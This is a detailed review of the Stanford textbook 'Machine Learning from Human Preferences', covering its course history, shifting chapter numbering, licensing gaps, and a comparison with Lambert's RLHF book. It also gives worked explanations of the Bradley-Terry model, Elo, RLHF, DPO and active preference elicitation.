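# The Stanford Textbook "Machine Learning from Human Preferences"

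## The book, the course it came from, and its use

*Machine Learning from Human Preferences* (2025) is a free online textbook by Sang Truong, Andreas Haupt and Sanmi Koyejo of Stanford University. It covers how to build systems that learn what people want from the choices they make, when an engineer would otherwise have to write the goal by hand. The authors wrote it for researchers, practitioners and graduate students who know some statistics, linear algebra, machine learning and Python. Much of the material comes from outside computer science. The oldest model the authors credit in the *Conclusion* is Thurstone's 1927 account, from psychology, of how people judge pairs of things.

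The book deals mostly with pairwise comparisons, which are records that a person chose one of two options over the other. For example, a person might read two chatbot replies and mark the second as better. From many such records, a statistician can infer each option's utility, a number for how much people value it. Nobody observes utilities directly, so a model has to connect them to the choices. The book usually uses the Bradley-Terry model, in which the chance that one option beats another depends only on the difference between their utilities.

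In *Introduction*, the opening slides of the 2024 course, Koyejo gave several reasons for collecting judgements instead of specifying the goal. Some qualities, such as being funny, are hard to put into a formula, and judging an answer is often easier than describing the ideal one. He also warned that judges tend to favour long answers and an authoritative tone, and that the labelling often depends on low-paid work.

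Much of the current interest in such data comes from two ways of training language models. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), as defined in the book's *Glossary*, has three steps. People compare pairs of a model's outputs, developers fit a reward model that turns those judgements into a score, and the developers then train the language model to score well. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the language model directly on the comparisons, without a separate reward model.

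Koyejo teaches the course behind the book and advises both of his co-authors. Truong works mainly on the measurement of AI systems, according to his Stanford homepage. Haupt holds a joint postdoctoral position in computer science and economics, according to his Stanford profile. He received his doctorate from MIT in February 2025 under a committee split evenly between the two fields, according to the Foresight Institute's profile. The economics is easy to see in the book, which includes a reading path for people trained in discrete choice, the branch of economics that models how people choose from a set of options.

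### From student notes to a textbook

Learning from human feedback had become important in language modelling and reinforcement learning, but the staff of CS 329H wrote on Stanford's page for the autumn 2023 course that its methods were "largely reinvented independently in each subfield". To address this, Koyejo went back to the older literature. The recommended reading for the first lecture on preference models was Kenneth Train's 1985 book on the demand for cars, a 2000 econometrics paper by McFadden and Train, and Luce's 1959 treatise on individual choice. The DPO paper, then a few months old, was listed as additional reading.

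In *Introduction*, the first lecture of that autumn, Koyejo (2023) presented the subject as the foundations and strategies for "interactively querying humans". Students wrote up the sessions through a process much like academic peer review, in which a scribe submitted a draft, received feedback and answered with a rebuttal. For the 2 October lecture on preference models, the draft was due on 16 October, the feedback on 23 October and the rebuttal on 30 October. Scribes also covered the guest lectures, including two on mechanism design (the design of rules that give people reason to answer truthfully); one by Dorsa Sadigh on robotics; and one by Nathan Lambert, then at Hugging Face, on RLHF for language models. The book's acknowledgements list 25 people for early contributions and feedback.

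By autumn 2024, four homeworks had replaced the scribing. Stanford's page for the 2024 course groups the lectures under three themes: models of preference; the measurement and optimization of preferences; and values, alignment and human-centred design. Koyejo told students in the slides, "Our textbook is available online", and gave an address on Truong's personal Stanford page. *CS329H*, an overview of that year's slides (Koyejo and Truong, 2024), numbered the introduction 1 and choice models 2. These numbers matter for the renumbering described below. The book's preface is dated May 2025 and signed "THK", for the three surnames. The book now has its own Stanford site.

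Truong and Koyejo have since paired a second textbook with a course. Truong's homepage lists the "living textbook" *AI Measurement Science* (2026), and Stanford's course catalogue lists a spring course of the same name under Koyejo.

### The contents, and an order that keeps changing

The August 2026 version has seven chapters in three parts. The short titles in the table come from the book's pages of April and May 2026.

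| Part | Chapter | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Foundations | 1. Foundations | Models of how people choose, Bradley-Terry among them, and the assumption that the odds between two options do not depend on what else is on offer |
| Learning | 2. Learning | Estimating utilities from comparisons, all at once or one at a time as chess ratings do |
| Learning | 3. Elicitation | Choosing the comparisons that teach the most |
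| Learning | 4. Decisions | Acting well while the utilities are still uncertain |
| Society | 5. Aggregation | Combining the preferences of people who disagree; voting theorems; mechanism design |
| Society | 6. Whose? | The value judgements hidden in technical choices; fairness |
| Society | 7. Conclusion | Open problems, such as feedback richer than pairs and the oversight of tasks that people cannot easily judge |

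The chapters are meant to be closely linked. The authors ask instructors to stress that updating chess ratings after every game amounts to fitting the Bradley-Terry model one comparison at a time, that DPO implicitly favours the answers with the highest average win rate, and that the same measure of information is used both to choose questions and to audit fairness. If these links hold, a reader who skips chapters also misses connections to the chapters they do read.

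The chapter numbering has been less stable than the content. In June 2026 the chapter *Whose?* was numbered 6, but its text referred to Foundations as chapter 2, Learning as chapter 3, and so on up to Aggregation as chapter 6. Its lecture plan referred to sections 7.1 to 7.6. Stanford's slides for the Learning chapter, in a copy from May, have the same mismatch and place active learning in chapter 4. Probably the introduction used to count as chapter 1, as it did in the 2024 slides, and each later chapter's number dropped by one when the authors stopped numbering the introduction.

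A second shift was under way by November 2026. The decisions chapter, previously chapter 4, had become chapter 3, *Action*, displacing Elicitation. The lecture plan still listed sections 4.1 to 4.7, and the overview still described "Chapter 3" as the one on collecting data efficiently. Elicitation's new position can only be inferred, because the latest full chapter list, from August, has the old order.

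The best clue is the course. Stanford's *CS329H Machine Learning from Human Preferences* (2026), the page for the autumn 2026 class, sets out eighteen sessions. Apart from an introduction and a summary, they fall into five units:

- Foundation (three sessions): choice data, the Bradley-Terry model, and models with several hidden factors
- Learning (six sessions): estimation, the choice of informative questions, RLHF, DPO, and active elicitation for language models
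- Action (three sessions): assistance games, in which a machine helps a person whose goals it does not know, and methods for choosing under uncertainty
- Inversion (two sessions): style control, which corrects for judges' taste for certain kinds of presentation, and the limits of human rationality
- Aggregation (two sessions): the impossibility theorems of voting theory, fairness, and the pooling of information

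If the book is following the course, the material from Elicitation has moved into Learning. Action would then be third, as it is in the November copy, a new chapter on inversion would be fourth, and Aggregation would remain fifth. The fate of "Whose?" is harder to guess. In the course, fairness now shares a session with information aggregation, and the inversion problem, which filled the opening part of "Whose?", has its own unit.

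The textbook has used the term "inversion problem" in two senses. In "Whose?" it means the difficulty of inferring what people want from what they do. A reviewer who writes short reviews may be less expert, or may just be writing at midnight after a long week. In the April 2026 glossary, it meant the way a preference-learning system can turn a fairness guarantee at one stage into an unfair result at a later one. The glossary entry directed readers to a section entitled "The Inversion Problem: Behavior vs. Preferences", whose title fits only the first meaning. That meaning is also the older one. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and colleagues (2023) used it in *The Inversion Problem* to warn researchers against treating good predictions of behaviour as knowledge of what people want. They imagine a "smart" pantry that records what its owner eats and restocks itself to match. Its predictions could be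 excellent even if the owner would prefer it to stock different food.

"Chapter 3" referred to one chapter in August 2026 and a different one in November, so anyone who cites or assigns the book should give the chapter's title and the date they read it.

### Distribution and teaching

The book is a set of web pages with embedded Python examples. Every chapter has exercises at three levels of difficulty, discussion questions, and short self-tests. Boxed warnings appear where a method rests on an assumption that often fails, and the authors ask instructors to treat them as core material. One, in the chapter *Action*, is about the assumption of fixed utilities, on which all the chapter's guarantees depend, although people's tastes drift and language models change during training. The April 2026 glossary has 47 entries.

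In April 2026, Stanford's *Teaching Materials* page offered a slide deck for the introduction and for each of the first six chapters, along with four problem sets covering Foundations, Learning, Elicitation and Decisions. There were no problem sets for Aggregation or "Whose?", so an instructor who wanted to set graded work on voting theory or fairness had to build it from the exercises in the chapters.

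The same tilt shows in the four reading routes that the authors recommend:

- for practitioners and applied courses, chapters 1, 2 and 4
- for people who know discrete choice, a skim of chapter 1 and then chapters 2 and 4
- for people with a deep background in machine learning, chapters 2 to 4
- for courses on computing and society, chapters 1, 5 and 6

(These numbers are as of August 2026.) Only the last route includes the chapters on combining preferences and on whose preferences count. *Machine Learning from Human Preferences* says in its *Conclusion* that fairness constraints and participatory design are "not add-ons but essential components", but its suggested route for practitioners leaves out the chapter that argues this.

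For a ten-week quarter, the authors suggest about two weeks each for chapters 1 and 2, one and a half for chapter 3, two and a half for chapter 4, and one each for chapters 5 and 6. For a fifteen-week semester, they suggest stretching every chapter in proportion. They mark both the models that go beyond Bradley-Terry and the background on reinforcement learning as optional. Making the reinforcement learning background optional is a little surprising in a book that uses language models as its running example, but a reader can follow the statistics of comparisons without it.

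Koyejo's own class now differs somewhat from the format that produced the notes. In autumn 2026, a project counted for 50% of the grade, three written quizzes for 30%, and two twelve-minute oral exams for 20%. Students also had to complete eight weekly fifteen-minute interviews with an AI system, and they lost marks if they missed three or more. They could use any generative AI tool on the project if they reported how they had used it and took responsibility for the result. Haupt was one of the guest lecturers.

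The book's suggested citation names Stanford University as publisher and 2025 as the year, but leaves the field for a DOI, the permanent identifier that most academic publishers assign, empty. The front page gives no licence and has no link to a source repository, PDF or print edition. This hardly matters to students reading online, but it does affect instructors elsewhere. The authors say that others can adapt the slides and problem sets to their own courses, but without a licence the terms are unclear. There is also no public record of changes and no fixed edition to cite, which is inconvenient because the chapters have moved.

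### Reception, and the comparison with Lambert's book

There is little evidence so far of how widely people use the book outside Stanford, and no known independent review. The clearest case of outside use is Aadirupa Saha's course at the University of Illinois Chicago, *RLHF Theory for AI-Alignment and Fine-Tuning LLMs* (2025). Saha listed it as one of seven books the lectures would draw on, but the schedule assigns sections from several of the others and none from this one. Truong, Haupt and Koyejo cover dueling bandits at length (a learner picks two options at a time and is told only which one won), but Saha sent students to a survey and a research paper for that topic. The book is therefore a background reference in the course, not a set text. In research, *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference* (October 2026) includes the book in its bibliography, which shows that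 the researchers knew of it but not whether they thought it was good.

The natural comparison is with Nathan Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025). Lambert gave the guest lecture on RLHF in Koyejo's course on 29 November 2023. Six months later, he bought a web domain and began the book, according to the changelog on its site (Lambert, 2026). He drafted the first chapters in August 2024 and added one on preferences that December.

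Lambert's aim is narrower and more practical. His subtitle describes the book as a short introduction "focused on language models", and he explains that he wrote it because the RLHF workflow lacked standard references. He wants to give readers the minimum they need to try a toy implementation or start on the literature, and he says the book is "*not* a comprehensive textbook". It is organized around post-training, the work that turns a raw language model into a usable assistant. In *5 useful things you'll learn in my new post-training textbook*, a post on his newsletter Interconnects, he divides the history of post-training into three eras: general research on learning from preferences until about 2018, the adaptation of that research to language models from 2019 to 2022, and the period since ChatGPT. The book also has a chapter on distillation, the training of one model on another's outputs.

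The books differ most plainly in where they discuss preferences themselves. Truong, Haupt and Koyejo devote their first chapter to what a model of choice assumes about people. Lambert agrees that human preferences are "at the center of the RLHF process", but he doesn't discuss their nature until chapter 10, followed by preference data in chapter 11. He is also more sceptical. In *On "Preferences" and Preference Data*, a lecture that accompanies those chapters, he says developers use preferences "when there is no right answer" and argues that they are an imperfect way to pose the problem. Truong, Haupt and Koyejo also acknowledge problems with human preferences, which they call noisy, inconsistent and dependent on context. They respond with more theory of choice and aggregation, while Lambert discusses the trade-offs developers face when collecting the data. Lambert's book will get readers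 further, sooner, if they are about to fine-tune a language model, but anyone who wants to know what the Bradley-Terry model assumes, or who works on recommendations, surveys or robots, has more reason to start with the Stanford book.

Lambert's book is more finished as a publication than the Stanford textbook. Manning published a print edition in July 2026, and Lambert is still correcting the free web version. The source has been public since May 2024 and includes a licence file for the chapters. By 1 February 2026, 1,488 users had starred the repository and 134 had copied it to make their own versions, according to Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source projects. Stars measure attention more than teaching value, and Lambert has a newsletter that can attract them. But the public repository also lets readers report errors and see when a chapter changed. Readers of the Stanford book have to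 infer such changes from old chapter numbers left in the text.

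## From the Bradley-Terry model to RLHF and DPO

The textbook's main argument starts with random utility, an assumption about how people choose, and ends with the formula that developers use to train language models by DPO. Under this assumption, a person values each option at a fixed utility plus a random amount, which stands for mood, attention and anything else the analyst can't observe, and picks the option with the highest total at that moment. Economists have used the idea for forecasting. In *Human Preference Models*, a lecture from the course, Koyejo gives the example of Daniel McFadden, who predicted demand for the San Francisco Bay Area's rail system before it was built.

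### From noise to probabilities

The choice probabilities depend on the shape of the noise. The usual choice is Gumbel noise, for which the probability that a draw falls below t is exp(−exp(−t)), with a separate, independent draw for each option. Suppose option A's total comes to t. For A to win, every rival's total has to fall below t, and for a rival with utility u the probability of that is exp(−exp(u − t)). Multiplying these probabilities adds up the rivals' exp(u) terms, and averaging over all values of t leaves a simple ratio, the logit formula:

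P(choose A) = exp(u(A)) / [exp(u(A)) + exp(u(B)) + exp(u(C)) + …]

With only two options, the formula reduces to the Bradley-Terry model, where σ is the logistic function:

P(A beats B) = σ(u(A) − u(B)) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(u(A) − u(B))))

In the Bradley-Terry model, if A has utility 1 and B has utility 0, A wins with probability 0.731. Adding the same constant to both utilities doesn't change this probability, so utilities have no natural zero. Koyejo's slides also suggest that utility "may be invariant to monotonic transformations". Such transformations preserve the ranking but can change the probabilities. For example, doubling both utilities raises A's probability of winning to 0.881.

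The Plackett-Luce model extends this to full rankings by treating a ranking as a series of choices. The person picks a favourite, then a favourite among the rest, and so on. An option's strength is defined as exp(u). If A, B and C have strengths 3, 2 and 1, the probability of the ranking A, B, C is 3/6 for choosing A first, times 2/3 for choosing B over C, or 1/3. Sorting the options by their noisy totals gives the same probabilities, according to the statistical survey *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry Model* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026).

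The Rasch model and Thurstone's model are both closely related to Bradley-Terry. In the Rasch model, from educational testing, a student answers a question correctly with probability σ(ability − difficulty). Among cases where the student gets exactly one of two questions right, the ability cancels, leaving a Bradley-Terry comparison in which the easier question is more likely to "win". Thurstone's model uses Gaussian noise. Stanford's glossary for the book describes it as practically similar to Bradley-Terry, which is fair for pairs, since with suitable scaling the two curves never differ by more than about one percentage point.

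A good fit to Bradley-Terry therefore doesn't show that the noise in people's utilities follows a Gumbel distribution. The model can also be derived without noisy utilities, and *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley–Terry model* (2023) presents several such derivations. Fang and colleagues cite one that fixes each option's average score and then leaves the outcomes of the pairwise comparisons as uncertain as possible.

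The book's *Conclusion* on Stanford's site dates the Bradley-Terry model to 1952 and gives its purpose as ranking chess players. The date is right for Bradley and Terry's paper, but the paper's title, as listed in the book's own slides, begins "Rank Analysis of Incomplete Block Designs", which are experiments in which each judge or batch gets only some of the treatments. Ernst Zermelo had already published the same model for chess in 1929, for tournaments in which everyone plays everyone, and he called the parameters *Spielstärken*, or playing strengths. The mistake about the model's purpose doesn't affect the mathematics, but the experimental setting is closer to RLHF than chess is, because each labeller sees only a few of the possible replies.

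### What independence of irrelevant alternatives buys, and how it fails

In the logit formula, the odds of choosing A over B are exp(u(A) − u(B)), so they don't depend on any other option. This property is called independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA), and the psychologist Duncan Luce made it an axiom of his theory of choice in 1959.

Ten options make 1,013 possible menus of two or more, and a full table of choice probabilities for all of them has 4,097 free entries. Under IIA, nine utilities determine the whole table, with the tenth set to zero. This also lets a learner predict choices for pairs that nobody has compared.

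In the standard counterexample, a commuter is indifferent between driving and taking a red bus, and the city adds a blue bus that differs only in colour. The logit formula gives each option a probability of 1/3. *Additive RUM* (Lee, 2024) gives a more plausible split, in which the car keeps its 1/2 and each bus gets 1/4. The odds of car against red bus ought to rise from 1:1 to 2:1, but IIA holds them at 1:1. The error comes from assuming independent noise, when whatever puts the commuter off one bus today almost certainly puts them off the other. Koyejo's slides fix this with Gaussian noise that can be correlated across options, but this adds parameters and loses the simple formula.

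This matters even for pairwise comparisons, where there is no third option to add, because Bradley-Terry also constrains how the odds for different pairs relate. If A beats B at odds of 2:1 and B beats C at 3:1, A must beat C at 6:1. An example in Indiana University's *Random Utility Models 2*, which credits it to the economist Gérard Debreu, breaks this rule. Someone is torn between a trip to Rome and a trip to Paris. They always prefer Paris plus a dollar to Paris alone, yet they remain torn between Rome and Paris plus a dollar. If we change "always" to 95% of the time, Bradley-Terry predicts that they choose Paris plus a dollar over Rome 95% of the time, when the true figure is about half.

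Something similar could easily happen with chatbot replies. Nearly everyone would prefer a reply to the same reply with a typo in it, but the typo tells us little about how the reply would fare against a different one. Switching to Thurstone's curve would not help as long as the noise stays independent. Fang and colleagues show that a whole family of models based on utility differences shares a property that the Paris case violates, called strong stochastic transitivity. Under this property, if A beats B at least half the time and B beats C at least half the time, A must beat C at least as often as the higher of those two rates.

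When people's tastes differ, a population can violate IIA even if each person satisfies it. For example, a population might consist of two equally large groups choosing among three options. The strengths of A, B and C are 9, 1 and 9 for the first group, and 1, 9 and 1 for the second. When only A and B are on offer, the population splits evenly. When C is added, the first group divides most of its support between A and C while the second mostly stays with B, and the overall shares become about 28%, 44% and 28%. The odds of A against B have fallen from 1:1 to roughly 2:3, although nobody's view of A or B has changed. Because every pair splits evenly, Bradley-Terry would fit the pairwise data perfectly with three equal utilities, and the fit would not reveal the violation. This seems to me the more serious failure for language models, because their developers usually pool many people's judgements.

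One remedy is a mixture model, which gives each hidden group its own utilities, but Fang and colleagues call such models "notoriously difficult to analyze". In another line of work, *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* starts with the data, defining the preference information in a set of comparisons without first assuming that every reply has a hidden quality score. It then examines when such scores can capture that information.

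In *Human Preference Models*, the follow-up to Koyejo's lecture, Truong raises a more basic objection to choice models: people often choose by intuition, and their answers depend on how the question is worded or which option is the default, as with retirement plans and organ donation. He partly answers this objection by saying that a modeller can always add more context to the model. However, the modeller still has to know which context mattered and have recorded it.

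### Estimating the utilities

If the model holds and only the utilities are unknown, maximum likelihood chooses the utilities that make the recorded comparisons most probable. This means maximizing the sum of log σ(u(winner) − u(loser)) over all comparisons. The gradient for an option's utility is the sum, over its comparisons, of the result (1 for a win, 0 for a loss) minus the predicted probability of a win. Fitting raises the utility of an option that wins more than predicted, and stops when every option's predicted number of wins equals its actual number.

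This log-likelihood is always concave, because log σ is concave and is applied to a difference of utilities. Stanford's slides for the Learning chapter call it "concave when the comparison graph is connected", where the graph links any two options that someone has compared, but connectedness matters for uniqueness rather than concavity. If no chain of comparisons links the films in a dataset to the books, raising every film's utility by 5 leaves the likelihood unchanged, so the data can't rank films against books. Even when the graph is connected, an option that has won all its comparisons has no finite estimate, because the likelihood keeps rising as its utility goes to infinity. A penalty on large utilities solves this, and the one in the slides is equivalent to a Gaussian prior centred on zero.

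Bayesian inference keeps the whole distribution of plausible utilities instead of the single best set. The slides start with a standard normal prior for each utility and multiply it by the likelihood. The resulting normalizing constant cannot be computed exactly, so the slides use the Metropolis-Hastings algorithm to draw samples. The algorithm proposes a small random change to one utility and always accepts it if the new value is more probable. Otherwise, it accepts the change with a probability equal to the new value's probability divided by the old value's. The samples eventually follow the posterior distribution, and their spread shows how uncertain each utility is. The computing time becomes a problem with the 10,000 to 100,000 or more comparisons that the slides give as typical of production.

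The Laplace approximation is cheaper. It finds the peak of the posterior and fits a Gaussian whose width matches the curvature there. The book uses it with Gaussian processes, which let the reward be a flexible function of an option's features. Here the slides need some care. They give each comparison, with predicted win probability p, a single term p(1 − p) on the diagonal of the curvature matrix. That works if the unknowns are differences, one for each comparison. If the unknowns are the options' own rewards, as the rest of the derivation has it, each comparison also needs a term −p(1 − p) linking the two options. A student who codes the formula as printed will treat a comparison as if it had measured each option separately, and will get the wrong error bars. (The p(1 − p) term is also the Fisher information of the comparison, which the book later uses to choose questions.)

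### Elo as one step at a time

Elo ratings, which come from chess, avoid refitting by updating the two players' utilities after each game. The winner's utility rises by a small step size times the difference between the result (1 for a win) and the predicted chance of winning, and the loser's falls by the same amount. Suppose the players again have utilities 1 and 0, and the favourite loses despite a 0.731 chance of winning. With a step size of 0.1, the favourite's utility drops by 0.0731 to 0.927 and the underdog's rises to 0.073, so the favourite's chance in a rematch would be 0.701. If the favourite had won, each utility would have moved by only 0.027, because that result was more expected.

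The Elo update is exactly one step of stochastic gradient ascent on the Bradley-Terry likelihood, using a single comparison. The slides call the step size the "K-factor", but chess ratings use a larger scale, on which one unit of utility is about 174 points. Szczecinski (2026) shows in *New insights into Elo algorithm for practitioners and statisticians* that K is the step size multiplied by the scale, so a step size of 0.1 corresponds to a K of about 17.

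Szczecinski also proves that, for games that end in a win or a loss, the Elo update matches the likelihood gradient only if the expected score is the logistic function. Arpad Elo's 1978 book followed Thurstone in using the Gaussian curve, so Elo's original system only approximates a likelihood method. The Bradley-Terry model also does not account for draws. For games with several possible outcomes, Szczecinski finds an exact match between Elo and a different model when the outcomes' scores are evenly spaced.

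Although Elo's update follows from the Bradley-Terry model, an individual rating can be unreliable. The slides correctly state that Elo converges to the maximum-likelihood estimate if the step size shrinks over time. But rating systems usually keep it roughly constant to follow players who improve or decline, so the ratings keep fluctuating. Szczecinski shows that this noise distorts predictions made directly from the ratings, and that adjusting the scale used for prediction makes them substantially better. When he applied the method to six years of FIFA's ranking of men's national football teams, the ratings of the vast majority of teams had not converged.

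The Learning slides then apply maximum likelihood, Bayesian estimation and Elo to simulated language-model data. The data consists of 50 responses, each described by 8 numerical features, and 200 pairwise comparisons with 10% label noise. The true utility is a linear function of the features. According to the slides, all three methods recovered utilities that correlate with the true ones.

The simulation is a useful check that the methods work with little data. Each response appears in only eight comparisons on average, and the 200 comparisons cover at most 16% of the 1,225 possible pairs. But the slides also describe the setup as one that "mimics production RLHF data characteristics", which overstates the similarity. The simulation uses a single true utility for everyone, so it can't show what happens when people disagree. Its errors are also random, which makes them the easiest kind to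 handle because they tend to average out. If labellers consistently favour long answers, as Koyejo warned in the first lecture, more data will increase confidence in the estimates without removing the bias.

### From a reward model to DPO

Chess players play many games, so each can have their own utility. A language model rarely writes the same reply twice, so the reward model in RLHF is a neural network that computes the utility r(x, y) of any reply y to a prompt x. Fang and colleagues classify this as a Bradley-Terry model in which utility depends only on features, with no separate term for each option. For a preferred reply w and a rejected reply l, the training loss is −log σ(r(x, w) − r(x, l)), the negative of the same log-likelihood as before.

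In the last step of RLHF, developers also keep the language model π from straying too far from the reference policy π₀, the model they started with. The objective, in the form that Manning's edition of Lambert's book gives it, is to maximize

average reward − β × KL(π ‖ π₀)

where KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, is the average of log(π(y|x)/π₀(y|x)) over the replies that π produces. The number β sets the price of departing from the reference policy. Without this penalty, the language model could drift towards strange replies that the reward model happens to overrate. Developers usually do this step with a reinforcement learning algorithm called PPO.

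Truong's lecture derives DPO, which needs no reinforcement learning, in a few steps, beginning with the fact that the objective above has an exact solution. For each prompt, define

π*(y|x) = π₀(y|x) × exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

where Z(x) is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to 1. Substituting this into the objective turns it into β log Z(x) − β × KL(π ‖ π*). The first term doesn't depend on π, and the second is largest, at zero, when π equals π*. So the best policy takes the reference policy and makes each reply more or less likely according to its reward.

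Nobody can use this formula directly, because computing Z(x) would mean adding up every possible reply. But taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

r(x, y) = β log(π*(y|x)/π₀(y|x)) + β log Z(x)

and the Bradley-Terry model needs only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt. Z(x) is the same for both replies, so it cancels. Replacing π* with the model in training gives the DPO loss for one comparison:

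−log σ( β log(π(w|x)/π₀(w|x)) − β log(π(l|x)/π₀(l|x)) )

In a toy example, the reference policy gives two possible replies probability 0.5 each, their rewards are 1 and 0, and β is 1. The best policy gives them probabilities 0.731 and 0.269, so the log-ratios to the reference policy are 0.380 and −0.620. Both are lower than the true rewards by log Z, which is 0.620, so log Z cancels when one is subtracted from the other, and the difference is exactly 1.

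The DPO gradient resembles the Elo update. Each comparison raises the log-probability of the preferred reply and lowers that of the rejected one, in proportion to the gap between 1 and the predicted probability of that preference. But Elo changes only two ratings at a time, while a DPO update changes weights that the language model uses for every reply. The DPO loss is also not convex in those weights, so the guarantees for fitting utilities don't carry over. The slides describe DPO as maximum likelihood for Bradley-Terry, which is true of the loss but doesn't make DPO training as dependable as fitting a table of 50 utilities.

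The equivalence between DPO and RLHF assumes that the comparisons follow Bradley-Terry, that the language model is flexible enough to represent π*, and that there is enough data to determine the rewards. The first condition generally fails when people disagree, which is why DPO then favours high average win rates. With limited data, the comparisons provide little information about replies unlike those the labellers saw. An RLHF developer can at least produce new replies during training and score them with the reward model, though the scores may be wrong.

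Truong argues for DPO on the grounds that the RLHF pipeline is complex and unstable, and that a separate reward model adds another source of error. Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* likewise describes methods of this kind as far simpler to implement. But Truong also sees reasons to keep an explicit reward model, since developers can reuse it and examine it to learn what the labellers seem to value. DPO still defines a reward through the log-ratios, but that reward is tied to one language model and its reference policy.

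The slides recommend choosing β by cross-validation, which means testing how well different values predict comparisons held out of training. This can't work for a fully flexible language model, because the best policy makes the same predictions whatever the value of β. In the toy case, halving β to 0.5 changes the best policy from 73/27 to 88/12, but the larger log-ratios exactly offset the smaller β, so the predicted probability that the first reply wins a comparison stays at 0.731. In practice β affects how training proceeds, so held-out predictions may differ somewhat. But their accuracy mostly measures how well the model has learned the labellers' choices, not how far it should act on them, which is what β is supposed to determine.

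## Choosing questions and acting on uncertain answers

The fitting methods above take the comparisons as given, while the book's chapters on elicitation and action cover how to choose what to ask and what to do with the answers. In *Elicitation*, the learner picks questions to measure people's utilities as precisely as possible. In *Action*, the learner has to serve people while still unsure what they want, so each choice affects them as well as providing information about their preferences. On Stanford's site, the authors describe this as the difference between reducing uncertainty and managing it. For example, a company reduces uncertainty when it pays labellers to compare chatbot replies, and has to manage what remains when it decides which reply to show the next customer.

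### What one comparison teaches

Fisher information is the expected curvature of the log-likelihood, with the sign flipped. Suppose two options differ in utility by d, so the first wins with probability p = σ(d). As in the fitting methods, the slope of the log-likelihood is the result (1 if the first option wins, 0 if it loses) minus p. That slope changes with d at the rate −p(1 − p) whichever option wins, so the Fisher information is p(1 − p).

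An even match therefore provides 0.25 units of information, while a 90/10 match provides only 0.09 because its result is more predictable. Information adds up over independent comparisons, and the variance of an unbiased estimate can't be lower than one divided by the total information. A hundred even matches could reduce the standard error of d to 0.2, while matches at 90/10 would need about 278 comparisons to do the same.

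Adaptive exams use the same calculation. The next question is the one the student has closest to a 50% chance of getting right, given the current estimate of their ability. This is slightly circular, because finding an even match requires the utilities the learning algorithm is trying to estimate. *Inversion*, now chapter 4 of the book, describes active elicitation as "assuming we know which comparisons to request". In practice, the algorithm uses its latest estimates and updates them after each answer.

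An even match also teaches the learner nothing if it already knows that the person is indifferent between the two options, because the answer will be a coin flip. Stanford's slides for *Elicitation* therefore score a question by the entropy of the predicted answer minus the entropy that would remain if the utilities were known. For the indifferent person, that is one bit minus one bit, or zero. If the person has a strong preference but the learner has no idea which way it goes, the score is nearly one bit.

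### Several unknowns at once

When utility is a weighted sum of an option's features, the unknowns are the weights. A comparison between options whose features differ by x contributes the information matrix p(1 − p)xxᵀ. There is no single way to rank matrices, so statisticians use several criteria. Suppose one set of questions yields 10 units of information about a person's taste for brevity and 1 about their taste for humour, while another set yields 3 about each:

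| Criterion | What it optimizes | 10 and 1 | 3 and 3 | Prefers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-optimal | Sum of the variances (lower is better) | 1.10 | 0.67 | 3 and 3 |
| D-optimal | Determinant of the information matrix (higher is better) | 10 | 9 | 10 and 1 |
| E-optimal | Information in the worst-measured direction (higher is better) | 1 | 3 | 3 and 3 |

D-optimal design shrinks the overall volume of uncertainty, though it may leave one direction poorly measured. Its practical advantage is that the value of the next question is easy to compute as log(1 + p(1 − p)xᵀΣx), where Σ is the current covariance of the weights. The term xᵀΣx is the learner's variance about the difference in utility, so a question scores well if the two answers are about equally likely and the learner is still uncertain about that difference.

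Near-even comparisons aren't always the most informative for estimating weights, although the slides present their value as a principle that underlies every method in the chapter. With a single feature whose weight is 1, the information from a comparison is p(1 − p)x², where x is the difference in the feature between the two options and p is the probability that the person picks the better one. The comparison is even only when x is 0, and then it gives no information. The information is highest when x is about 2.4, where the person picks the better option 92% of the time.

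A few questions can be enough to learn a preference. In a robotics example from the slides, a simulated car drove erratically before any comparisons, kept to its lane after 30 and avoided collisions after 70. In metric elicitation, an expert compares classifiers, and the choices show how that expert weighs missed diseases against false alarms. If there is only one trade-off to find, a binary search can narrow a 90-degree range of possible answers to under one degree in seven halvings.

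### Active DPO and the 80% claim

A language model has far too many weights for an exact information matrix. Kveton, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Active Learning for Direct Preference Optimization*, get around this by treating the model as log-linear in the features of its last layer. The curvature of the DPO loss then has the same form as before,

β² × sum of p(1 − p)φφᵀ

where φ is the difference between the last-layer features of two replies to the same prompt. Their algorithm, ADPO, fits the model to the labels so far, computes p for every unlabelled pair, and asks about the pair that most increases the log-determinant. It then refits and repeats.

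Stanford's slides teach ADPO but leave Kveton and colleagues' paper on it out of their reference list, and they differ from the paper in two places. Kveton and colleagues designed a variant, ADPO+, to save computation on data that people have already labelled, but the slides present it as a way of choosing unlabelled pairs. The slides also say that the paper's error bound, which shrinks as d/√n for d features and n comparisons, applies to the model's parameters and is minimax optimal. Kveton and colleagues prove the bound for the logits (the log-odds of preferring one reply to the other), and they note that another analysis would give a bound that grows only with √d, apart from logarithmic factors. With 2,000 features and 10,000 comparisons, d/√n is 20, which is too large to guarantee much about any single prediction.

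Kveton and colleagues first turned the image datasets CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 into preference data by picking a random class as the preferred one and simulating choices with a logistic model. They then trained Llama-3.2 and Phi-3 language models on Nectar, a dataset of chatbot replies. The baselines were random selection and two earlier selection methods. They report that ADPO and ADPO+ performed well in both settings, but the abstract and list of contributions don't include a figure for how many labels were saved. The image experiments mainly check the mathematics, since the simulated choices follow the model that the theory assumes.

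So the paper's main findings don't explain the claim on the slides' overview page that well-chosen comparisons "can save 80% of annotation cost", and the slides give no source for it. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) has the nearest published figure. Its method matched or beat static baselines with as little as one-sixth of the annotated data, a reduction of up to 83%, but nothing links this figure to the one on the slides. The slides also mention robots that needed 5 to 10 times fewer demonstrations, but that reduction came from pretrained representations, not from choosing questions.

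Fisher information gives a rough idea of when an 80% saving is plausible. For a single utility difference, replacing 90/10 matches with even ones saves 64%. To save 80%, the matches being replaced must be as lopsided as 95/5. That could happen if many of the candidate replies are obviously bad, but probably not if a strong model wrote them all.

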